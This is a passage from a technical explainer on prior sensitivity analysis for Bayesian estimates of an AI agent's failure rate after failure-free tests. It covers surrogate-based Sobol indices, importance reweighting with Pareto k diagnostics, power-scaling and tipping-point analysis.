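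Most outputs are not polynomials, so the expansion has to stop at some degree. The number of terms grows quickly, from 21 with two hyperparameters and a total degree of at most 5 to 3,003 with eight hyperparameters and a total degree of at most 6, the setting for the epidemic model. Ordinary least squares can't determine 3,003 coefficients from 1,000 outputs. Darges and colleagues therefore used sparse regression, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many of them to zero. They chose the size of the penalty by tenfold cross-validation.

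### Sparse-weight extreme learning machines

The second surrogate is a small neural network. Darges, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2022), in *Extreme learning machines for variance-based global sensitivity analysis*, developed it for models in general. An extreme learning machine has a single hidden layer whose weights and biases are drawn at random and then left alone. Only the output weights $\beta_j$ have to be fitted, which is a linear least-squares problem. With an exponential activation function, the network is

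$$\hat F(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j\,e^{b_j}\prod_{l=1}^{d}e^{w_{jl}x_l}.$$

Each term is a product with one factor per input, so its average over independent inputs is a product of one-dimensional integrals. For an input uniform between 0 and 1, the integral is $(e^{w}-1)/w$. The variance and the Sobol indices follow from integrals of the same kind.

The product form also causes a problem. Every neuron multiplies functions of all the inputs together, so the network tends to find interactions that aren't there. The 2022 paper demonstrates this with the function

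$$f_\delta(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{15}x_i+\delta\prod_{j=1}^{15}(1+x_j),$$

in which δ controls the strength of the interactions. The networks had 300 neurons and 900 training points. As δ fell towards zero, the surrogate's error fell but its Sobol indices became less accurate, because it overstated the interactions.

Part of the explanation may be how the paper measures the surrogate's error. It divides the error by the overall size of the function, including its mean, whereas Sobol indices depend only on variation around the mean. When δ is zero, the function averages 7.5 and has a standard deviation of about 1.1, so an error of 5% of the function's size would be about a third of its standard deviation. Analysts who use a surrogate to compute Sobol indices should compare its error with the output's standard deviation.

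The remedy in the 2022 paper is to set each hidden weight to zero with probability p before fitting. A neuron with one remaining weight depends on only one input, and a neuron with two can represent an interaction between two inputs. If p is 0.9 and there are 15 inputs, a neuron keeps 1.5 weights on average. The analyst chooses p by comparing the results of several values on settings held back from the fit. In the later tests on priors, Darges and colleagues trained these sparse-weight networks on 800 settings and held back 200.

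### Why smoothing helps, and when it doesn't

A surrogate with few coefficients can't fit every random error in the outputs, so it averages many of them out. In the earlier example of noisy outputs, direct sampling produced an apparent total index of about 0.05 for a hyperparameter with no influence. A degree-5 polynomial in m, c and that third hyperparameter has 56 coefficients, 35 of them on terms that include the third. Fitting this polynomial to 1,000 outputs by least squares reduces the apparent index to about 0.002.

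That calculation assumes independent errors, which is reasonable if every output comes from its own chain, but reweighted outputs all use the same draws. If the chain visited high failure rates too often, the outputs for neighbouring priors will all be too high by similar amounts, and so will a smooth curve through them. Smoothing does remove irregularities that arise when a few heavily weighted draws dominate some settings, but the shared part of the error shrinks only with more draws.

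Panin derives how fast the indices improve as the number of settings n grows. For least squares with the polynomials that suit uniform inputs, the bound on the squared error of an index shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-2p/(2p+d)}\ \text{with noise},\qquad \left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right)^{-p/d}\ \text{without noise},$$

where d is the number of inputs and p is now a measure of the function's smoothness. The first rate holds when p is more than half of d. With p = 4 and two hyperparameters, doubling the number of settings cuts the bound by a factor of about 1.7 with noise and almost 4 without. With eight hyperparameters, the factor is only about 1.4 in either case. Noise therefore matters most in small, smooth problems, while in larger ones the number of hyperparameters is itself the main obstacle.

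### Tests on a straight line and an epidemic

Darges and colleagues first tested the whole procedure on a problem with a known answer. They fitted a straight line to four noisy measurements, with normal priors on the intercept and slope. The four hyperparameters were the means and variances of these priors, each ranging from 0.5 to 1.5. The quantity q was the intercept squared plus the slope squared. Its exact posterior mean is the sum of the intercept's and slope's squared posterior means plus their posterior variances, so finding the true indices requires no chain.

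They then ran one chain under the covering prior and recomputed the indices with more and more of its 100,000 draws:

| Output | Draws for the correct ranking of total indices | Draws for the total indices to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of q | about 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Posterior variance of q | about 2,500 | about 10,000 |

Both surrogates gave similar results. The variance needs more draws because it depends on q², which gives the largest draws much more influence.

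The epidemic model had four unknown rates: infection, recovery, the rate at which exposed people become ill, and a shared rate of births and deaths. The data were 15 noisy counts of infected people in a simulated population of 1,000. The output was based on the basic reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects), which was about 2.8 in the simulation. Its posterior mean, posterior variance and value at the posterior's peak each depended on eight hyperparameters.

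In a run of 150,000 draws from one chain, the ranking for the posterior mean stayed the same after the first 40,000. The larger indices settled sooner than the smaller ones, and the posterior variance again needed more draws than the mean. The prior mean and variance for the recovery rate and the prior variance for births and deaths had almost no influence on any of the outputs. To check this, Darges and colleagues fixed those three hyperparameters at their nominal values and varied the other five. The distributions of all three outputs hardly changed.

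This second test is weaker evidence than the first because nobody knows the true indices. The two surrogates agreed closely, but for the posterior mean and variance, both were fitted to outputs from the same chain. Their agreement therefore does little to rule out errors in the draws. Running fresh chains at a few hyperparameter settings would have tested the reweighting directly.

Neither test involved an AI model or a record without failures. The straight-line problem had four measurements to constrain two unknowns, and its candidate priors differed from one another much less than Beta(1, 1) differs from Beta(0.01, 0.99). The draw counts are therefore only a rough guide for AI evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES examples use four chains of 2,000 to 4,000 draws, which give 8,000 to 16,000 draws in total. That is more than the straight-line problem needed but fewer than the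 40,000 in the epidemic model. This comparison may be too pessimistic, since the HiBayES sampler is more efficient and its successive draws are probably less redundant.

### Many chains and an emulator

Vernon and Gosling (2017), in *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses*, still run repeated chains, but far fewer of them. They treat the whole Bayesian analysis as a slow computer program, run it at a modest number of hyperparameter settings and fit a Gaussian process, which they also call an emulator, to the results. The emulator predicts the output at a new setting from the outputs at nearby ones, with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the settings already tried. Because each chain's output contains sampling error, they add a small independent variance, called a nugget, so that the fitted curve needn't pass exactly through every point.

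A tentative rule of thumb is at least ten runs per input, though complicated functions often need more. Eight hyperparameters would then need 80 chains, which would take about 13 hours at ten minutes each, while 10,000 chains would take 69 days. Models of pass-or-fail results usually take much less computation to evaluate than systems of differential equations, so this method may well be practical for an AI evaluator.

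Vernon and Gosling expect reweighting to work badly when the posteriors differ greatly in location and shape. Their first example has ten data points and two uncertain assumptions: the standard deviation of the prior, and how much the likelihood mixes two distributions. They ran 35 chains of 200,000 steps and found posteriors so different that reweighting one sample would probably fail. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

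The same example shows why an analyst should explore the whole range of settings. With one mixture of likelihoods, raising the prior's standard deviation from 0.8 to 2 lowered the posterior's standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.46. Additional chains confirmed that this effect was not an artifact of the emulator.

Other experts can use the fitted emulator to estimate results under their own assumptions. For an expert who chose a prior standard deviation of 1.5 and an equal mixture of the two likelihoods, it predicted a posterior mean of 2.596, with an emulator standard deviation of 0.020, and a posterior standard deviation of 0.533, give or take 0.003. Vernon and Gosling imagine a rule that requires a different action if the posterior mean is below 2.6 and the posterior standard deviation is below 0.47. The predicted mean is too close to 2.6 to tell which side it falls on, but the predicted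 standard deviation is clearly above 0.47, so the expert can rule out the different action without running another chain.

Their second example reanalyses the annual flow of a river in New Hampshire. The six inputs are four prior hyperparameters, the correlation between one year's flow and the next, and the weight of a heavy-tailed alternative to the normal prior. They ran 100 chains, and the emulator's uncertainty was generally about 1% of each output's range. For the posterior mean flow, the prior mean had a first-order index of 71% and a total index of 99%. The year-to-year correlation had a first-order index of 1% but a total index of 24%, so it mattered almost entirely through interactions, probably with the prior mean.

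There is also a compromise between one chain and many. Cameron and Pettitt (2014), in *Recursive Pathways to Marginal Likelihood Estimation with Prior-Sensitivity Analysis*, pool draws from a series of distributions that lead from the prior to the posterior, treat them as draws from a single mixture and reweight that mixture to other priors. The same idea works with a few posteriors under deliberately different priors. If $n_j$ of the n draws come from the posterior under prior $\pi_j$, the weight of a draw becomes

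$$r_i=\frac{\pi_\xi(\theta_i)}{\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,\frac{\pi_j(\theta_i)}{P_j}}.$$

The constants $P_j$ no longer cancel, but the pooled draws determine their ratios as long as the distributions overlap. In the running example, an evaluator could take half the draws from the posterior under Beta(1, 1) and half from the one under Beta(0.01, 0.99). Each posterior's density is then at most twice the mixture's density everywhere, so no single draw could dominate the results for either prior.

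### Carrying the surrogate's error into the indices

An index computed from a surrogate looks exact even if the surrogate is poor. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, a review by Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), recommends treating the surrogate's coefficients as uncertain and giving them a posterior of their own. For a polynomial chaos expansion with normally distributed errors and a flat prior on the coefficients, the change is simple. The analyst replaces each squared coefficient in the index formula by its posterior average:

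$$E[c^2]=(\text{posterior mean of }c)^2+\text{posterior variance of }c$$

In the running example, the interaction has a coefficient of 30. If its posterior standard deviation were 5, its contribution to the variance would rise from 900 to 925. With the same standard deviation, a term whose coefficient is estimated as zero would contribute 25 instead of nothing. The analyst can get a range for each index by drawing whole sets of coefficients from their posterior and computing the indices for each set. If the ranges for m and c overlapped heavily, the analyst would know not to rank one above the other.

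Ranftl and colleagues point out that averaging the index over the coefficients' posterior generally gives a different answer from averaging its numerator and denominator separately. They prefer separate averaging because it is easier to compute. They also argue that a Gaussian process doesn't fully account for surrogate error if the analyst holds its settings fixed, such as how quickly correlation fades with distance. Vernon and Gosling held that setting fixed in their first example, so their emulator's standard deviations may be somewhat too small.

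According to Ranftl and colleagues, this approach keeps a sensitivity analysis meaningful even when the surrogate isn't accurate enough by itself. This requires describing the errors correctly. A regression that assumes independent errors will be overconfident when fitted to reweighted outputs, because it treats 1,000 outputs from one chain as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Repeating the whole calculation with a second, independent chain would show how much the indices vary with the draws.

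## When reweighting fails and how that shows

Reweighting fails when the posterior under the new prior depends on values that the chain rarely or never visited. Analysts usually check for this with two numbers computed from the weights, the effective sample size and Pareto k. These can reveal a region with too few draws, but not one with no draws. Both problems can easily occur after a test without failures.

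### Effective sample size

The effective sample size depends only on how the total weight is divided among the draws. If $\tilde w_i$ is draw i's share, then

$$\text{effective sample size}=\frac{1}{\sum_i \tilde w_i^2}.$$

This gives 4,000 for 4,000 equal weights and 1 if one draw has all the weight. In the earlier example, the five draws reweighted from Beta(0.5, 0.5) to the uniform prior each had between 3% and 43% of the weight, so together they counted as about 3.4 draws.

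The formula leaves out the output, as Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, point out. With many draws, the move from Beta(0.5, 0.5) to the uniform prior keeps 64% of their worth, which suggests that the analyst needs 1.6 times as many draws as fresh sampling would. For the mean failure rate, the figure found earlier was 2.7, because the draws with the largest weights also have the largest failure rates. A better error estimate for a particular output F, the weighted mean of q, is

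$$\text{Var}(F)\approx\sum_i \tilde w_i^2\,\big(q(\theta_i)-F\big)^2.$$

Both formulas rely on the draws they are meant to check, so the effective sample size stays high if the chain missed the region where the weights would have been large.

### Pareto k and smoothing

Pareto k measures how slowly large weights become rarer (it has nothing to do with the k that counted failures earlier). For most standard distributions, values y above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with density

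$$p(y)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(1+k\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/k-1}.$$

Here σ sets the scale and k sets the shape. When k is positive, the probability of a weight above t eventually falls in proportion to $t^{-1/k}$. Weights ten times as large are 100 times rarer if k is 0.5, but only 13 times rarer if k is 0.9. The weights have a finite variance only when k is below 0.5 and a finite mean only when k is below 1.

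Pareto smoothing uses the same fitted curve to stabilise the estimate. From S draws, it takes the largest 20% of the weights or the largest 3√S, whichever is fewer, so 4,000 draws give 189 weights. It fits the curve to these weights, replaces them with evenly spaced quantiles of the curve, and caps each at the largest original weight. This reduces the influence of any single extreme weight. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) tested the method in an earlier version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, using two exponential distributions for which k was about 0.66. Estimates from the raw weights still made large jumps after 100,000 draws, while the smoothed estimates were much steadier.

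The usual working limit for k is 0.7. Vehtari and colleagues derive it from a rule of thumb that a reliable smoothed estimate needs $10^{1/(1-k)}$ draws. This is 100 draws when k is 0.5, about 2,200 when it is 0.7, 100,000 when it is 0.8 and ten billion when it is 0.9. For a given number of draws $S$, the same rule limits k to $1-1/\log_{10}S$, which is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000. The formula would allow 0.8 for 100,000 draws, but Vehtari and colleagues keep the limit at 0.7 above about 2,000 draws. Beyond 0.7, bias outweighs random error, and the standard error no longer measures how wrong the estimate is. The 10 in the formula is an ad hoc choice that fits their simulations, so a k of 0.69 is not much safer than one of 0.71.

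### Infinite variance after a clean record

In the running example, k has an exact formula. Suppose the chain ran under a Beta(a₀, b₀) prior and the analyst wants results for Beta(a₁, b₁), with a₁ smaller than a₀. For failure rates near zero, the weight is proportional to $\theta^{-(a_0-a_1)}$, so it exceeds a large value t only when θ is below about $t^{-1/(a_0-a_1)}$. After a clean record, the base posterior gives rates below a small value x a probability proportional to $x^{a_0}$. Putting these together,

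$$P(\text{weight}>t)\ \propto\ t^{-a_0/(a_0-a_1)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{a_0-a_1}{a_0}=1-\frac{a_1}{a_0}.$$

The variance is infinite when a₁ is at most half of a₀, and k exceeds 0.7 when a₁ is below 0.3a₀. Neither condition depends on the number of clean episodes, so a longer test without failures would not help.

The table shows how this affects the mean failure rate, in failures per million episodes. The base prior is uniform, and the 4,000 draws lie at evenly spaced percentiles of the resulting posterior.

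| New prior | Pareto k | Exact mean | Reweighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 500 | 503 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.90 | 99 | 158 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.99 | 10 | 108 |

The smallest of these draws is a failure rate of about one in eight million. The share of the new posterior below that rate is 43% under Beta(0.1, 9.9) and 92% under Beta(0.01, 0.99). No draws represent that part of the posterior, so the reweighted mean cannot fall below about 103 per million, however small a₁ becomes.

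This error would carry over into the Sobol indices. Every optimistic prior would appear to give a mean of slightly more than 100 per million, so most of the difference between those priors would be missing from the output's variance. The surrogate wouldn't smooth the error away, because all the outputs use the same draws.

Reweighting can give an accurate estimate even when the variance is infinite, as in the first row. There, k is 0.5, well within the limit of 0.7, although the effective sample size never settles at a fixed share of the draws (32% of 4,000 draws, 21% of a million).

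Reweighting in the other direction is much safer. From Beta(0.5, 0.5) to the uniform prior, the weights are bounded, and the effective sample size stays at 64% of the draws however many the analyst makes. The base prior should therefore have more probability near zero than the candidate priors, but not far more than is needed to cover them. Reweighting to the uniform prior leaves an effective sample size of 11% of the draws from Beta(0.1, 9.9), but only 1% of those from Beta(0.01, 0.99).

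The problem eases quickly when the record contains failures. With f failures, the base posterior probability of a rate below x is proportional to $x^{a_0+f}$, and k falls to (a₀ − a₁)/(a₀ + f).

| Base prior | New prior | k, no failures | k, one failure | k, five failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
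| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

One observed failure is enough to bring Pareto k below 0.5 for every reweighting from the uniform prior. When the new prior is Beta(0.1, 9.9), the effective sample size is about 19% of the number of draws after one failure and 82% after five.

Hierarchical models have a similar problem with the spread τ between groups. If the data provide little information about τ, reweighting from a half-normal prior with scale s₀ to one with a larger scale s₁ gives a k of about $1-s_0^2/s_1^2$, or 0.94 for scales of 0.5 and 2. The base prior needs more probability at large values of τ, so it is better to run the chain with the larger scale.

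### Draws that were never made

Some conclusions depend on values so rare that an ordinary chain is unlikely to contain any. Suppose a failure rate above 1% would force the developer to recall the agent, at a cost of $10 billion. Under Beta(1, 1001), the posterior from the uniform prior, the probability of such a rate is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the expected cost of a recall is about $430,000, nearly as much as the $499,000 expected annual loss from missed harmful actions. But 4,000 independent draws contain an average of 0.17 rates above 1%, and 84% of such runs contain none. The estimated cost from those runs would be zero, with an estimated standard error of zero. The effective sample size would still be the full 4,000, because the draws were not reweighted.

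A change of prior can do the same. Suppose the chain ran under the uniform prior, and a colleague thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent practically never fails. The colleague's prior spreads that 10% evenly over failure rates below one in ten million and the other 90% evenly from 0 to 1. The exact posterior mean is then about 9 failures per million. But there is a 67% chance that none of the 4,000 draws is below one in ten million. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 4,000 and the reweighted mean is still about 998 per million, over a hundred times too high.

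Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that someone could construct a case where the tail looks thin because the sample missed it. They report that they never saw this in their simulations and applications, except with very few draws. This is less reassuring here than for ordinary regression models, because a narrow lump of probability near zero is a natural way to express a belief that an agent is safe, and a sample could miss that lump.

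Equal weights also appear when the new prior allows values that the base prior excludes. If the base prior were uniform from zero to one in 1,000 and the new one from 0 to 1, every draw would again have the same weight. The reweighted mean would be 418 per million instead of the correct 998, and the probability of a rate above one in 1,000 would be zero instead of the correct 37%.

An analyst can catch both errors by comparing the two priors. In the colleague's case, the ratio of the new prior density to the old one reaches about a million, while the largest ratio among the draws is 0.9. In the other case, the ratio is infinite for rates above one in 1,000. When the highest possible ratio is far above the highest among the draws, the new prior favours values the chain may not have reached. Whether those values matter also depends on the likelihood, which after a clean record is close to its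 maximum for every rate near zero.

### Many parameters, missed regions and correlated draws

Small mismatches multiply when a change of prior affects many parameters. Suppose the data determine each parameter to within a standard deviation of 0.0002 under a very wide prior, and the new prior has a standard deviation of 0.0001. For one parameter, the effective sample size after reweighting is 60% of the number of draws. For ten independent parameters it is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, even though the weights are bounded. Vehtari and colleagues reweighted 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed Student t distribution to a normal one. The weights were bounded in every case, but by 128 dimensions only a few draws had any practical weight. Their estimate of k rose above 0.7 as the number of dimensions grew, although in theory k is negative for bounded weights.

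In a model of ten kinds of work, changing only the top-level prior avoids most of this problem, because the weights then depend only on the groups' shared centre and spread. Replacing the groups' normal distribution with a Student t makes each weight a product of ten ratios, one per group. If the ratios were independent and each alone kept 80% of the effective sample size, together they would keep about 11%.

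A chain can also miss a whole region of the posterior. A clean record has at least two explanations: the agent rarely fails, or the scorer rarely detects its failures. A model that includes both might have separate regions of high probability, and chains that all start in one may never reach the other. Their estimates would then agree, and the weights would not reveal the missing region. Starting the chains from widely scattered values makes this less likely, as does a base prior that treats both explanations as plausible.

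Successive draws from a chain are correlated, so even before reweighting they carry less information than the same number of independent draws. Vehtari and colleagues correct for this by dividing the estimated variance of the output by the chain's relative efficiency. If 16,000 draws are equivalent to 4,000 independent ones and reweighting keeps 64% of those, the analyst has the equivalent of about 2,560 independent draws. Ignoring the correlation would give 10,240.

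### Tests of the 0.7 limit

In *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, Hu and McEwen (2026) tested the limit on a different output, the Bayesian evidence. The evidence is the probability of the observed data under a model before the model is fitted to them, and scientists use it to compare models. It is the constant P that cancels from the ordinary weight formula. For each new prior, Hu and McEwen reweighted existing draws, estimated the evidence from the result, and ran a new chain if k was above 0.7.

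Their first experiment used the data and the narrowest prior from the ten-parameter calculation above. The effective sample size stayed close to the full number of draws for the four widest alternative priors and was about 65% of that number for the next widest. For the narrowest prior, the effective sample size was close to zero, k exceeded 0.7, and the estimated evidence was clearly wrong. The second experiment used a curved, two-parameter likelihood and moved a narrow prior progressively further from the values that fitted the data. The effective sample size was low for every alternative prior, but the estimate was wrong only for the most distant one, where k again exceeded 0.7.

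The limit identified both bad estimates, while a strict rule on effective sample size would have rejected several good ones in the second experiment. But two failures are weak evidence for a general rule. In both experiments the base prior was much broader than the alternatives, so neither tested reweighting from a narrow prior to a broader one.

They also reanalysed a cosmological measurement of a ratio that can be extremely small. The base prior gave equal probability to each power of ten between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, so, as in the running example, it put far more probability near zero than a uniform prior does. Reweighting to a uniform prior from 0 to 1 reduced the effective sample size to only 6.3% of the number of draws, but k was 0.10, and the evidence estimate agreed with those from two full reruns within the stated errors. Reweighting took less than one core-hour, compared with over 1,000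 for a full rerun.

A second alternative used the same kind of prior as the base but started at 10⁻⁵. The effective sample size after reweighting was 41% of the original, and Hu and McEwen reported a k of minus infinity. They use this value when the weights are practically equal, because the Pareto fit then breaks down, and they interpret it as showing that the posterior is insensitive to the change of prior. That was reasonable in their case because the new range lay inside the old one. In the colleague's example above, the same convention would also give minus infinity, but the conclusion would be badly wrong. Equal weights support that conclusion only if the analyst has checked that the new prior doesn't favour values outside the region the chain explored.

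Ohigashi and Sugasawa (2025) compared reweighting with refitting more directly in *Efficient Prior Sensitivity and Tipping-point Analysis for Medical Research*, using a simulated cancer trial that borrowed control patients from an outside source. They varied the scale of a half-normal prior on a spread τ from 0.10 to 1.00 and ran the base chain at 1.00, the widest setting. The effective sample size fell from 80,000 at that setting to 20,000 at 0.10. The treatment effect became conclusive at a scale of 0.26 with reweighted draws and 0.25 with fresh chains. Running the fresh chains took 202 minutes, compared with one minute for reweighting.

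To get equally weighted draws, they resampled 64,000 from the original 80,000 in proportion to the weights. At the narrowest setting, many of the resampled draws must be repeats, so their effective sample size cannot exceed about 20,000. An analyst using this method should keep the effective sample size calculated before resampling.

### What to do instead

The simplest remedy is a broader base prior, which requires running one new chain. The Sobol example varied the prior mean from 0 to 0.02 and the prior strength from 1 to 19, so a ranged from 0 to 0.38. With Beta(0.1, 9.9) as the base, k would exceed 0.7 for about 24% of those priors. A base prior with a = 0.02 would reduce that to about 5%, and the effective sample size at a = 0.38 would still be about 9% of the draws.

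If no single base prior covers the candidates well, the analyst can use the pooled draws described earlier. With an equal mixture of the posteriors under Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.01, 0.99), the effective sample size is at least 50% of the number of draws for either prior and about 20% for Beta(0.1, 9.9), which lies between them. With draws from the Beta(0.01, 0.99) posterior alone, it would be only 1% for Beta(1, 1).

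Moment matching moves the draws instead of only changing their weights. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2023) uses it when Pareto smoothing isn't enough. The algorithm computes the weighted mean and variance, shifts and stretches the draws to match them, calculates new weights and repeats. In the running example, the log-odds of failure have a posterior standard deviation of 1.3 under a uniform prior and 10 under Beta(0.1, 9.9). Stretching the draws by the ratio of these would lower k from 0.9 to about 0.2. But the first rounds would stretch them too little, because the original draws understate how far the new posterior extends. Each round also requires computing the likelihood at the new positions, which is quick for pass-or-fail results but slow for a system of differential equations.

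The last resort is to run a new chain at every setting where k remains above the limit. If 5% of 1,000 settings need one and each takes ten minutes, the runs take about eight hours in total. Omitting those settings would be quicker but would distort the Sobol indices, because the flagged priors are not a random selection. In the running example, they are the ones with the lowest a. It also helps to run a few new chains at settings where k is acceptable, especially at the corners of the ranges, because they can reveal a region that the base chain never visited.

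## Checks that need no distribution over priors

A Sobol index requires a probability distribution over the hyperparameters, which can be as hard to defend as the prior itself. In the running example, halving the range for the prior mean reversed the ranking. Analysts can avoid this problem by asking narrower questions. Power-scaling shows whether the posterior moves when the prior becomes slightly stronger or weaker. A tipping-point analysis finds how far the prior must move before the decision changes. Bounds give the highest and lowest output that any prior in a set can produce. Analysts still have to choose a decision rule or a set of priors, but they don't have to say how probable each prior is.

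### Making the prior slightly stronger

Power-scaling raises the prior density π(θ) to a power α near 1. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. A normal prior keeps its mean, and its standard deviation is divided by √α. Raising the likelihood L(θ) to a power has roughly the effect of multiplying the number of independent observations by α. Kallioinen and colleagues estimate both effects by reweighting draws from one chain, with weights

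$$\pi(\theta)^{\alpha-1}\ \text{for the prior},\qquad L(\theta)^{\alpha-1}\ \text{for the likelihood}.$$

If the output is the posterior mean of a quantity q, then at α = 1 its slope per doubling of α is ln 2 times the covariance between log π(θ) and q(θ) across the draws.

Their introductory example has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, and data equivalent to a normal likelihood centred on 5 with standard deviation 1. The posterior mean follows from the usual formula for combining normal distributions:

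| Change | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| None | 4.31 |
| Square the prior (α = 2) | 3.79 |
| Take the prior's square root (α = 0.5) | 4.63 |
| Square the likelihood | 4.63 |
| Take the likelihood's square root | 3.79 |

Strengthening the prior pulls the posterior mean towards 0, and strengthening the likelihood pulls it towards 5. If the prior standard deviation were 10 instead of 2.5, the posterior mean would be 4.95, and squaring the prior would lower it only to 4.90.

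To summarise the change in the whole posterior, Kallioinen and colleagues compare its cumulative distribution before scaling, P, with the one after scaling, Q. They use the cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$\text{CJS}(P\|Q)=\int P\log_2\frac{2P}{P+Q}\,d\theta+\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\int(Q-P)\,d\theta$$

$$\text{distance}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{CJS}(P\|Q)+\text{CJS}(Q\|P)}{\int(P+Q)\,d\theta}}$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The diagnostic, D, is how fast the distance grows per doubling of α, estimated from steps of 1% on either side of α = 1. Steps this small usually keep the weights nearly equal and Pareto k low. Kallioinen and colleagues treat a D of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal distribution, a D of 0.05 corresponds to the mean shifting by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. The threshold is a convention, and they suggest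 adapting it to what counts as a meaningful change in the model being checked.

Comparing D for the prior with D for the likelihood suggests a cause:

| Sensitive to the prior? | Sensitive to the likelihood? | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate |
| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | No, or much less | The data are weak relative to the prior |

The normal example shows a conflict. As an example of weak data, Kallioinen and colleagues describe a researcher who expects an event in about one case in 1,000 and then observes no events in 100 cases. They don't specify a prior, but with Beta(1, 999), D would be about 0.38 for the prior and 0.04 for the likelihood.

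They found a conflict in real data when they predicted body fat from 13 measurements. Every coefficient had a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For wrist circumference, D was 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood. Wrist circumference varies much less than abdomen circumference (variances of 0.83 and 102.65), so the same prior was far more restrictive for the wrist coefficient. Rescaling each prior to its variable changed the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86 and reduced its prior sensitivity to 0.00.

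Kallioinen and colleagues defend this change because the original prior was unintentionally restrictive. They say that changing it might have been wrong if someone had chosen it from prior knowledge. They also warn against repeatedly adjusting the prior until the check no longer flags it. In the running example, an analyst who ignored this warning could switch to the uniform prior, which the check never flags.

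### Blind spots after a clean record

Raising a beta density to the power α gives another beta density:

$$\text{Beta}(a,b)\ \longrightarrow\ \text{Beta}\big(1+\alpha(a-1),\ 1+\alpha(b-1)\big)$$

If a and b are both 1, power-scaling changes nothing. After 1,000 clean episodes, a uniform prior therefore has a D of exactly 0, while D for the likelihood is about 0.42. According to the table, the data dominate, yet switching to Beta(0.01, 0.99) would lower the mean failure rate a hundredfold. Kallioinen and colleagues say that power-scaling doesn't affect flat priors, but someone who saw only the zero could easily be reassured. The problem is less obvious with Beta(1, 999), where scaling changes b but leaves a at 1, and a matters most after a clean record.

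Beta(0.5, 0.5) causes a different problem, because squaring its density gives a = b = 0. After 1,000 clean episodes, the posterior density would be proportional to $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{999}$. The area under this curve is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution and has no mean. Reweighting a finite set of draws would still produce a number, but it would be meaningless.

The 1% steps avoid this, and D for Beta(0.5, 0.5) is at least 0.29, which is a correct warning. But D for the likelihood is also at least 0.29, so a reader using the table would wrongly diagnose a conflict between the prior and the likelihood. Strengthening either one lowers the mean. For Beta(0.01, 0.99), even a 1% step is too large. It cuts a from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the exact posterior mean from 10 to 0.1 per million, with a Pareto k of 0.99.

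An analyst can avoid both problems by converting the prior to log-odds before raising its density to the power α. The conversion multiplies the density by θ(1 − θ), so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(αa, αb), which has the same mean and α times the strength. Squaring the uniform prior now gives Beta(2, 2), which doubles the posterior mean to 1,992 per million, and no positive α makes the posterior improper. But the analyst still can't test a different prior mean this way.

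Testing small changes to a prior can also miss the effects of larger ones. In a study of 50 children with ear infections, Kallioinen and colleagues put an unreasonable prior on the variation between children. The diagnostic flagged the parameter for that variation but not the treatment effects, even though the estimates of these effects differed from those under more reasonable priors.

In a hierarchical model, an analyst should scale only the top-level priors, because also scaling the groups' shared distribution would change the groups' rates twice. Scaling the likelihood imitates having more episodes of each kind of work, but it doesn't imitate sampling more kinds of work.

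### The prior at which the decision changes

A tipping-point analysis covers larger changes to the prior and ties them to a decision. In Ohigashi and Sugasawa's procedure, the analyst chooses one hyperparameter and a decision rule, then tries a list of values for the hyperparameter, starting from its value in the base prior and moving in one direction. The tipping point is the first value at which the posterior meets the rule. An international guideline on trials in children, finalised in 2024, refers to this kind of analysis as a way to decide how much to rely on data from adults.

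Ohigashi and Sugasawa's simulated lymphoma trial had 280 treated patients, 140 controls and 100 external controls. They varied the scale s of a half-normal prior on τ, the standard deviation of the difference in log death rate between the two control groups. A smaller s makes the analysis rely more on the external patients. They would conclude that the treatment worked if the 95% credible interval for the ratio of death rates lay entirely below 1. They lowered s from 1.00 in steps of 0.01 and, with fresh chains, reached the tipping point, where the conclusion changes, at 0.25.

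A doctor can judge a value of 0.25 because it implies that death rates in the external controls and the trial's own controls typically differ by about 28% (0.25 on the log scale). Anyone who expects a much larger difference shouldn't accept the conclusion.

The earlier deployment rule for the running example requires the probability that the failure rate exceeds one in 1,000 to be below 5%. With a prior mean of 1% and a prior strength of 10, this probability is 2.4%, so the rule allows deployment. The probability reaches 5% if the mean rises to just under 2%, or if the mean stays at 1% and the strength rises to about 20. In both cases a, the product of mean and strength, is a little under 0.2. Because the prior has two hyperparameters, the tipping point is a curve, and everyone whose prior has a smaller a than the priors on that curve can agree to deploy.

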